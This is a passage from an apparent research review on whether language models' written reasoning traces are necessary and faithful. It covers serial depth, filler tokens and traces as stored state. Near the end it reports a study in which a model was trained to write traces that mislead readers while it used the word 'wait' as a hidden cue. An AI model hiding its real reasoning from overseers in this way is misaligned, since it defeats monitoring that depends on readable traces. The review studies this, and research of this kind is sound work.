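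For example, if a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, dose 0 means setting it to 4. Many experiments simply set a neuron to zero, which here is dose −2. That goes well beyond removing the difference between true and false, and the neuron now pushes harder towards "false" than it does on the false statement. For other pairs, setting the neuron to zero would be a different dose. Two experiments can give different estimates of how much a network repairs itself because they disturbed it by different amounts.

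A part that switches on only when the core fails should stay flat and then jump as the dose falls. Ahmad and colleagues found something close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose, "own" is what the part contributes at dose 0, and γ is its slope. A negative slope makes the part a counterweight. They examined 81 later parts that the core neurons could affect, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, while 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

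They then returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against the idea that the model uses spare heads only when the main ones fail. It doesn't show what the other three heads were doing, and the team didn't test the model in which McGrath and colleagues had found the Hydra effect. The true-or-false experiments read the verdict at a single token, and the 81 parts all had weights that favoured or suppressed words connected with truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights might be quite different elsewhere.

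The line also holds only for doses between +1 and −1. At stronger doses, some counterweights supported the original verdict. One in Gemma went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. So a part can work against an answer in a normal run but help produce it after a severe enough intervention. This is a reason not to infer a part's normal role from what it does in a damaged network.

These studies show that a component's importance can be very different from the effect of removing it. They all examine components within single forward passes, though, and none compares a written route with a hidden one.

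### Testing for a second route

We can learn more from several tests than from a single deletion. Each row of the table below describes a change to the multiplication and shows whether the model should still answer 408.

| Test | Both routes run | Memory stands by | Addition stands by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the addition | 408 | 408 | 408 |
| Remove the addition and the memory | not 408 | not 408 | not 408 |
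| Remove the addition, keep recall as it was | 408 | not 408 | 408 |
| Remove the memory, keep the adding as it was | 408 | 408 | not 408 |
| Start with neither, then supply the addition | 408 | 408 | 408 |

Removing both routes at once shows that the model has two ways of reaching the answer, but not which one it used. We also need to know what to remove. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three to consider. Mueller suggests building up a group by adding the component with the largest effect at each step. He thinks backups are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because we can disable the parts we know about and see which others start to affect the answer.

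With a trace, researchers can easily remove the written route but not the hidden one. Changing the question from 17 × 24 to 23 × 31 doesn't prevent recall, since the model may recall 713 instead. Deleting the question also removes anything else the model needed from it, so a wrong answer might only mean that the model no longer had its instructions.

We can apply the Halpern–Pearl test in practice by freezing the backup route. We record what the recall route did in the original run, remove the addition, and force the recall route to do the same thing. If it was inactive in the original run, it stays inactive and the model fails to produce the answer. Together with the reverse test, which removes the recall and freezes the addition, this distinguishes all three cases. Both tests require us to find the two routes inside the network and freeze one without disturbing the other.

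McGrath and colleagues go further and hold every other component at its original value when they define a component's direct effect. This works for the last layers at the final token, but it would make every trace look useless, because a written number can affect later tokens only through the attention layers. If we freeze everything after the number 340, changing it can't affect the answer. The experimenter has to freeze the backup route but not the written one.

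Counterweights make the result harder to interpret. In the example with 10 and 7 points, if we remove the component and freeze the counterweight, the score falls by 10 points. If we let the counterweight respond, it falls by 3. The first figure measures what the component itself adds, and the second measures what the whole network loses without it. Anyone who reports either figure as the component's "importance" should say which one it is.

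A sufficiency test checks whether one route can produce the answer by itself. Mueller recommends switching a component on in runs where it is normally inactive, as well as switching it off where it is active. For a trace, we could choose a product that the model can't recall or work out internally, supply two written partial products, and see whether the model then gives the right sum. If it does, the written route is sufficient. This test finds routes that single deletions miss, including both causes when an answer is overdetermined. But it is reliable only if the route works the same way when the other is absent, and it can't distinguish the route that produced the answer from an unused backup.

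## Which problems force a model to write its steps down?

For some problems, a model may be unable to compute the answer without using its written steps. A calculation's serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. If that number is more than one forward pass can carry out, the model can reach the answer reliably only by passing information through the text.

### Why no chain is longer than the stack of layers

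Write h(i, k) for the hidden state at token position i after layer k, and L for the number of layers. The starting vector h(i, 0) depends only on token i and its position in the text. After that,

h(i, k) depends on h(1, k − 1), h(2, k − 1), …, h(i, k − 1).

Every link in this network goes up by one layer, and it may also go to the right, because attention can read earlier positions. So any chain of results that build on one another has at most L links, however long the text is. With 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, the network computes 60,000 hidden states, but no chain among them has more than 60 links. Keeping old hidden states doesn't allow a longer chain, because a result from layer 40 at one position can feed only layers 41 and above at later positions.

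After the last layer, the model picks a token, and the program adds it to the text. That token enters the first layer as h(i + 1, 0), so the information it carries can go through all the layers again. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can distinguish at most 100,000 possibilities, which is far less than a hidden state can hold in its hundreds or thousands of numbers. But in a standard transformer, tokens are the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones, so a calculation that is too deep for L layers has to pass some of its intermediate results through tokens.

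Counting layers is a crude way to measure this, since one layer can do several things in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two results. Their "opaque serial depth" is the length of the longest such chain between one readable token and the next, for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the network. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so they calculate upper limits. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, the limit is

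11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. These are single additions and multiplications, and one step of ordinary reasoning may take a great many of them.

### Five cups

Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps any two of them. A model reads the list of swaps and has to report the final order.

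| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

A model can easily track the swaps if it writes out the row after each one. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so a few layers can compute it. A thousand swaps take a thousand rows but no extra layers.

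Even without writing, a 60-layer network can follow more than 60 swaps. It doesn't need a separate layer for each one, because it can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows where the cups are. The first two swaps together put the third cup first, the fifth cup third and the first cup fifth. The last two put the second cup first, the fifth cup second and the first cup fifth. The network can work out both combinations at the same time and then merge them. Each round of merging halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds.

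The serial depth of a problem is therefore the depth of the best method, which may be much less than that of the obvious one. Here the number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a network's number of layers is fixed. With enough swaps, any network will have too few layers unless there is a cleverer shortcut. Such a shortcut exists for four cups or fewer, but most complexity theorists believe there is none for five.

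### What longer traces add

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. In the first three classes of problems used here, a circuit's number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets, if each gate may take any number of inputs.
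- TC⁰ is the same, but also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These make counting possible. A TC⁰ circuit can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, a problem known as parity, and an AC⁰ circuit can't.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cups belong here.
- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

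Each class includes the ones before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that AC⁰ is known to be smaller than TC⁰, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller even than P.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out how the power of a transformer with a fixed number of layers depends on the length of its trace. With n for the length of the input, the results are roughly these:

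| Steps in the trace | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | little or nothing more |
| about n | all regular languages, including the cups |
| a power of n | exactly the problems in P |

The result in the first row was already known. A fixed-depth circuit can simulate each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits produces another fixed-depth circuit.

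Li and colleagues argue for the second row by showing that a circuit can check every possible short trace at once. If a trace has ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can process them all in parallel, check whether each token in a trace is what the model would have written at that point, and keep the answer from the one trace that passes. When the trace has about log n tokens, the number of possible traces grows only as a power of n, so the circuit stays within the class. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a looser limit, but they also know of no reasoning problem for which such a short trace would help.

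A regular language is a problem that a finite-state automaton can solve by reading the input once. An automaton for the cups needs 120 states, one for each possible row, and the model can write down the current state after each swap. For larger problems, Li and colleagues turn a whole circuit into a trace. The model writes the gates' values one at a time, each after the values of its inputs. For each gate, attention retrieves the two inputs from the text and an MLP layer applies the gate. Li and colleagues say that writing the value down resets its depth to zero. Merrill and Sabharwal instead have the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The text records every move and every symbol written, and attention finds the last symbol written at the machine's current place on the tape.

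In both constructions, the trace is the computation, step by step. But the constructions prove only that suitable weights exist. Training might never produce those weights, or might produce others that use the tokens differently.

### Serial and parallel tasks in small models

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One task, adding numbers modulo 7, is parallel enough for TC⁰. The other three probably aren't: rearranging five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and computing the output of a random circuit.

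A trace could help simply because the model sees every intermediate result during training, as well as the answer. To control for this, the team trained some models on "hints". These models learned to predict the same intermediate results as the models with a trace, but at earlier positions in the input. They could not write the results down and read them back, so they had no way to return a result to the first layer.

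On the five-object task, models without a trace mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five, while even shallow models with a trace did well. With a trace, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On addition modulo 7, the hints let shallow models do well up to moderate lengths, but the trace was still better on long inputs. The theory predicts this pattern, and the hints make the evidence much more convincing than a plain comparison of models with and without a trace. However, the researchers designed these traces and trained the models to reproduce them, so the results don't show what a model would write without a prescribed trace.

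### How long does the trace have to be?

Multiplication is in TC⁰, however many digits the numbers have. The theorems in the table therefore don't imply that a model must write down steps to compute 17 × 24, or even to multiply two 100-digit numbers. But transformers are known to be bad at multiplying long numbers without a trace.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how sensitive a function is to its input. A function is very sensitive if changing almost any digit of the input is likely to change the answer. Earlier work had found that transformers rarely learn such functions on long inputs, even when suitable weights exist. Parity is the extreme case, because flipping any bit flips the answer. In multiplication, the middle digits of the product are the most sensitive, and when the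 team trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers without a trace, its accuracy dropped on just those digits.

They then prove how long a trace must be in a simplified transformer, where each attention head reads exactly one position. For parity, the length has to grow in proportion to the input. Suppose the trace were much shorter than that. Then we could fix some of the input bits in a way that determined every token of the trace, and so the answer, while leaving most of the bits free. But nothing short of fixing every bit can settle parity. The same method gives these results:

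| Problem | The trace must grow at least with | Best trace they found |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Middle digit of a product of two N-digit numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network | the length of the list of links | the same |

A trace for multiplication can be much shorter than the method taught in school, which takes about N² steps. For parity, filler tokens can't replace the real ones in this model, because the number of filler tokens would have to grow faster than any power of N.

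Unlike the results about the cups, these proofs don't rest on an unproved conjecture, but they concern the worst case, and real attention heads can read many positions at once. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could solve the same problems with shorter traces. In their experiments, transformers learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits from traces that gave only every second or third running total, but not from traces that skipped many more totals.

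### From theorems to actual models

All these theorems are about what happens as inputs grow without limit. Any single problem has a fixed size, so a large enough network could solve it in one pass, if only by storing the answer.

A 2024 theorem, which doesn't rely on any conjectures, states that a transformer with a given number of layers must fail at a certain serial task once the input is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the theorem guarantees failure only for an input whose length in tokens is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

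Even so, models struggle with serial problems long before any theorem applies. Kurtulush made three models from the Qwen and Llama families answer 800 school-level word problems with and without a trace, and counted the calculations each problem needed. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Calculations needed | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
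| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 |

The last row contains only 14 problems. The gap was about as large when the problems had new names and numbers, so memorised answers can't explain it. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the trace added less than five points.

Kurtulush describes the word problems as "P-complete", meaning among the hardest in P, but this makes little sense for questions with at most a dozen or so calculations, because complexity classes apply only to problems of unlimited size. The results show what these three models had learned to do in one pass, not the limits of their architecture. The experiment also didn't control for the extra processing that a trace gives a model.

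Newer models can do far more without writing. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks, with no reasoning before the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent, next to those of the earlier GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
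| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The post also estimates Astra's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour. This is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone, which was about 30 minutes according to the post. The post's estimate depends heavily on an assumption. The benchmarks contained too few tasks that Astra couldn't do, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that it would score 0% on all of them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours, with practically no upper limit. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take two to four hours.

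Time is a poor measure of serial depth anyway, because a task can take a person half an hour without having many steps that depend on one another. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested depth more directly, with 24 questions that chain facts together. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Subramani then made the chain longer by replacing "Belgrade" with a description:

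| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The test is informal, with 20 or 50 attempts at each question, and the model may sometimes have skipped a link. But the rows differ almost only in the length of the chain, and Astra's accuracy falls each time the chain gets longer. Sol almost never succeeds once the question stops naming Belgrade. Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five links for Astra when some of the facts are rare, and two or three for Sol. People who know the facts could answer in under two minutes, well below Astra's supposed time horizon.

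### When hidden states can go back to the first layer

Subramani suspects that Astra does so well because it is a looped transformer, which feeds the hidden states from the top back in at the bottom and runs them through the same layers again. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treated the looping as a rumour in September 2026. Subramani suggests that a network may store many facts in its early layers. By the time a standard transformer has worked out that the city is Belgrade, it may already have passed the layer where it could look up the airport. A second pass would give it another chance to do so, even if the total depth at most doubled.

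A looped transformer can return a result to its first layer without writing a token, which the serial-depth argument assumes is impossible. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove that such a model needs only about as many passes as the longest chain of dependent operations in a computation, whereas the trace they construct needs about one step per operation. For 1,024 swaps of the cups, that could mean around ten passes instead of 1,024 written rows. Written traces keep one advantage in their analysis, because choosing tokens at random lets a model estimate some quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly.

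Other designs weaken the argument too. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that opaque depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Anyone who argues that a model had to write its steps down therefore needs to know how the model is built, and outsiders often don't know this about the leading commercial models.

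### What follows if the trace is necessary

Suppose a model can't track a hundred cup swaps internally, but always reports the final order correctly when it writes a trace. Some information about the cups must then pass through the tokens. This answers one worry from the discussion of backups, because the model couldn't have produced the answer through internal computation alone.

This argument applies if the model fails on problems like this one when it has to answer immediately, whether because no transformer of its size could succeed or because training never found the right weights. We therefore don't have to settle whether TC⁰ is smaller than P. We do have to make sure that the failures reflect the best the model can do, and that it hasn't memorized the answer to this problem.

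Even if a model has to write its steps down, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. The model could write every row of cups backwards and reverse the last row before answering. Each line would then misdescribe the table, but the answer would still be right. The model could also use any 120 different words as names for the 120 possible rows. The theorems don't distinguish between these codes, because they only constrain how much information has to pass through the text.

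Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect tokens to have their ordinary meanings because models first learn to imitate human writing. They add that this reason weakens the more later training rewards the model only for solving problems. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a definition under which tokens still count as rooted in natural language after any normal form of further training, including that kind. A measure like this can show how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows, but we would have to test the tokens to find out whether they have kept their meanings.

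Even when a model has to write steps down to solve a problem, it may also take steps that it doesn't write. A model that can handle three swaps in one pass could write only every third row. It could also use the same layers for computation unrelated to the cups. A later section looks at traces that are necessary but omit what shaped the answer.

The argument that a model must write its steps down doesn't apply to easy problems. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on the arithmetic problems among the 37 benchmarks without writing any steps first. If either model writes 340 + 68 before answering 408, it very probably didn't need to.

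## Is it what the steps say that helps, or the extra processing?

Writing out a trace changes several things at once. When a model writes 340 + 68 before answering, it has new text to read, it runs more forward passes, and each new token comes with hidden states that later positions can use. Any of these could explain why the answers improve. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three rival explanations:

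- The content of the written steps does the work, and the hidden states matter because the model needs them to write and read the text.
- The steps take place in the hidden states, and the text is only a partial report of them.
- Extra processing does the work, whatever form it takes.

Researchers test these explanations by replacing the text with the same number of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots. If the content matters, the improvement should disappear. If only the extra processing matters, the dots should help as much as the steps did. Under the hidden-state explanation, the improvement should survive if the hidden states only require more token positions, but not if they also depend on the text. So if dots help, researchers still have to look inside the network to find out whether it carries out the steps in its hidden states.

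A negative result is also hard to interpret, because dots can't add the kind of processing Wang has in mind. Wang uses "processing" to mean serial processing, in which each step builds on the one before. A dot is the same token whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps. In a standard transformer, only tokens that carry results can do that, so this version of the processing explanation also requires tokens with content, though people might not be able to read it.

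### The case for hidden states

Wang thinks researchers should look for reasoning in the hidden states by default, partly because of earlier studies. Researchers have predicted from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct before the trace reached it. They have also improved accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without having the model write a trace.

In experiments on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, Wang also compared methods that shape the written steps, methods that steer the hidden states, and methods that use the same amount of processing for extra attempts or searching. On school-level word problems, steering the hidden states beat the next best method by 1.9 percentage points. Shaping the written steps did best, by 2.3 points, on questions where the model had to follow a written plan for finding information, and extra attempts and searching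 did best, by 3.4 points, on competition mathematics. In a more direct test on the word problems, corrupting the text while protecting part of the hidden states did 4.9 points less damage than the reverse.

This is weak evidence about ordinary traces. The winning methods used only 1.25 to 2.25 times as much processing as a direct answer, so written steps had little chance to help. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a short answer. Written steps also did better where the experiment forced the answer to depend on them, so we can learn little from that result about how often answers depend on them otherwise.

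A more basic problem is that text can affect later tokens only through hidden states, so the two aren't really competing explanations. Once a model has read 340 in its own trace, some of its hidden states will contain 340, and damaging them will spoil the answer even if the number came from the text. Wang partly guards against this by checking that the chosen hidden states predict the outcome early on. But on the word problems, the early prediction scored only 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

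Wang's only evidence from filler tokens is a 2024 study of small models, and there is now much more.

### Dots instead of steps

Dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, and other early tests had the same result. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace collected for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests. However, real traces had raised accuracy by more than five points on only one of the eight, a set of algebra problems (from 28% to 43%), so on the other seven there was little improvement for the dots to reproduce. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) also found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from writing unrelated text, such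 as "a b c d e", before an answer.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use dots. The paper trained models with four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must output whether any three add up to zero in every position, ignoring the tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. With twelve strings of three digits, models with dots got 100% right, while models without dots got 66%, which is close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many steps. On a second puzzle, which involves undoing a disguise and then matching pairs, dots raised the best score from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% for a written trace.

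Dots suit 3SUM because the network can check many combinations at the same time. Each dot can add one pair of strings in one layer, then look in the next layer for a third string that completes the sum. The position that gives the answer then checks whether any dot found one. Twelve strings make 66 pairs, but no pair's sum depends on another's. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots still can't solve anything outside TC⁰, so dots shouldn't be able to replace the written rows for the five cups.

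The models needed a particular kind of training to benefit from dots. Half of their examples showed the sums of pairs written out, which taught them a method they could carry out in parallel. Models trained only on dots got about 71% on lists of fourteen strings, no better than models without dots. When the written examples solved the puzzle in steps that depended on earlier steps, eight of nine training runs failed to teach the model to use dots. People usually write their reasoning in dependent steps, so it seemed unlikely that ordinary text would teach a model this skill. Pfau and colleagues also expected integer addition to be too simple for dots to help large models.

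Large models have since gained from filler, including on arithmetic, without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, but GPT-4o gained from neither method.

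One reader suggested that the filler might have served only as a cue to try harder. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that it would get filler tokens and then leaving them out. The model scored 45.8% without the filler and 51.1% with it, so the tokens themselves accounted for the improvement.

The gain from filler was still small compared with the gain from a real trace. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems. Filler produced only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did, and counting to 3,000 instead of 300 didn't help further. For this model on these problems, most of the benefit of a trace seems to come from something that filler lacks.

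Filler can also help without giving the model more computation to use on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on problems after having them count from 1 to 100. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplying four-digit numbers, but Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either. When the researchers tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, the kinds that did the most harm with no worked examples in the prompt helped the most with ten. In one multiplication test, the gain persisted even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The model couldn't have used those positions to work on the problem, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in where the model directed its attention.

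### What the dots hold

To find out whether a model calculates at the filler positions, we have to look at its hidden states there. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They first measured how much filler helped, in per cent of questions correct:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
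| Add two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Find a letter in the name that answers a question | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve linked equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

In one of the questions, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). The team examined such sums with a logit lens, which shows which tokens a hidden state from a middle layer would make most likely if it were in the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum right, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When it got a sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but the total did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

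A logit lens can find information that the network doesn't use, so Brauer and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts and copied what the model had stored at the dots from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's token ranking, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The model therefore uses what it stores at the dots, though it evidently relies on other positions as well. In sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most often readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole row of dots.

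The team then built an automatic decoder that doesn't need to be given the right values. On questions the model answered correctly, the intermediate values were in the decoder's top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and task. When another language model interpreted the decoder's top 50 tokens, the best results rose to between 82% and 94%. Some of that increase came from clues such as the names of elements. In sums of two facts, the interpreting model still named both numbers in 28% to 39% of cases after the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones.

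The hidden-state explanation accounts well for dots, at least on tasks with such clear middle steps, but we can't assume that it also holds for written traces. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots, the intermediate values emerged through the layers in the same order as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Dots seem to give an ordinary single-pass calculation more room, while writing organises the calculation differently. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task, but the result fits the theory about what dots can't do.

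### Traces as program variables

A written trace contains numbers, words and symbols, which may not all matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested which of these a model needs. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on long multiplication and on a grid puzzle. The goal of the puzzle is to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down from the top left to the bottom right.

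In the grid puzzle, the trace lists the best total for reaching each square. If the first row begins 15, 5 and the second begins 41, 61, the best totals are 15, 20 in the first row and 56, 117 in the second. The 117 is 61 plus the larger of 20 and 56. Each total depends on earlier ones, so the trace works like the rows of cups. In multiplication, the model without a trace began to struggle when both numbers had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With a trace, it was almost always right.

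The team first removed the words from the multiplication traces, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on these shortened traces did about as well as models trained on the full ones, and sometimes better, so the wording had apparently contributed very little.

Next, the team stored the results in a form that people can't read. The model produced one special token for each single-digit multiplication instead of writing it out. The token's vector encoded the digit and the carry. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On the grid puzzle, where the vectors had to hold larger numbers, accuracy fell by 9 points at one grid size.

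This compression had a limit. When one special token stood for two neighbouring squares of the grid, the network had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between tokens instead of one. It could still do this for numbers of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger numbers fell to almost zero.

Zhu and colleagues changed one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what the written method gives with a carry of 4. Across 9,999 multiplications, the model's result matched the one predicted from the changed number in 7,383, or 74%. They conclude that the tokens work like variables in a computer program, because each stores a value and later steps use whatever value is there.

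Nearly half of the failures (1,291) were shortcuts. In 7967 × 1000, for example, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit in the working, but the model still copied 7967 into the result. Copying is a sensible way to multiply by 1, but it means the model didn't use the digit-by-digit working it had written out. Another 767 failures were errors in adding up the partial products, which may only mean that the model made a mistake with the altered numbers.

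These models had learned to reproduce one fixed method from up to 90,000 examples per problem size, so it isn't very surprising that they used the numbers as the method prescribes. The experiment shows that a trace can work like a set of variables, but it doesn't show that traces in ordinary prose do. The special tokens weren't readable, but they carried results back to the first layer, which dots don't do, and they worked almost as well as text. The comparison with dots is indirect because the models and training differ, but it suggests that a trace helps mostly by returning results to the network.

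### Reasoning tokens as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a general account of traces. They think we should treat reasoning tokens as state, meaning the information a process needs to continue, rather than as an account of the work. They compare a model to someone solving a problem in a room where their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read a whiteboard and add one word to it. The person would write down results they will need later, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking in between.

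Some researchers argue that tokens are the only thing that has to persist from one step to the next, because the model could recompute all its hidden states from the text. This is true, but it doesn't mean that a person can read the intermediate results in the text. In the experiments with dots, the tokens carry no results, and the model reads intermediate values from the hidden states at those tokens. The model could recompute those values from the question, but a person would have to look inside the network to see them.

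Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, we multiply each number in the list by its counterpart in the reversed list and add the results:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42.

The program writes one number at a time and rereads the whole list before writing the next. It needs every number on the list, but Levy and colleagues note that we wouldn't normally call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got 42. The list gives the results but leaves out the multiplications that produced them.

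We also can't tell from the list which method the program used. Another formula uses only the previous number and its place in the list, and gives 14 × 18 ÷ 6 = 42. A program using that formula would write the same list. We can distinguish the two programs by changing the 5 to 6 before the last step. The first program will then write 44, because the 5 appears in two of its products, while the other will still write 42.

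Levy and colleagues also describe a program that works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second, so it would write 1, 5, 42. (The paper lists the written values as 1, 2 and 5, which doesn't fit the description.) The program is just as reliable, even though it never writes half of its results.

In another version, the program adds ten to every number before writing it:

11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

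At each step the program subtracts ten from every number on the list, calculates the next Catalan number, and adds ten again. At the end it subtracts ten from 52 and reports 42. Someone who read the list literally would be wrong about every number on it, although the program uses them all correctly.

These examples show only that a trace could work this way. Levy and colleagues nevertheless state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. They do allow, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, that learning from human text may favour ordinary meanings. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, most edits had the effect that ordinary arithmetic predicted, so that model wasn't shifting its numbers.

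But training can push a model towards private codes. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing traces that would lead an untrained copy to a wrong answer. It learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The trained model used that word as a cue to go back to its first answer, while the untrained copy followed the argument. A reader would think "wait" meant the model was abandoning its first answer, when it was about to use it.

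Developers may also give up readable traces on purpose. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces tokens that have no meaning in any human language and trains models to use them as a reasoning trace. Levy and colleagues suspect that the tokens that work best as stored state may be hard to read, and that a model that has to explain itself clearly in the same tokens may have less room for the information it needs.

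### Does a trace count if people misread it?

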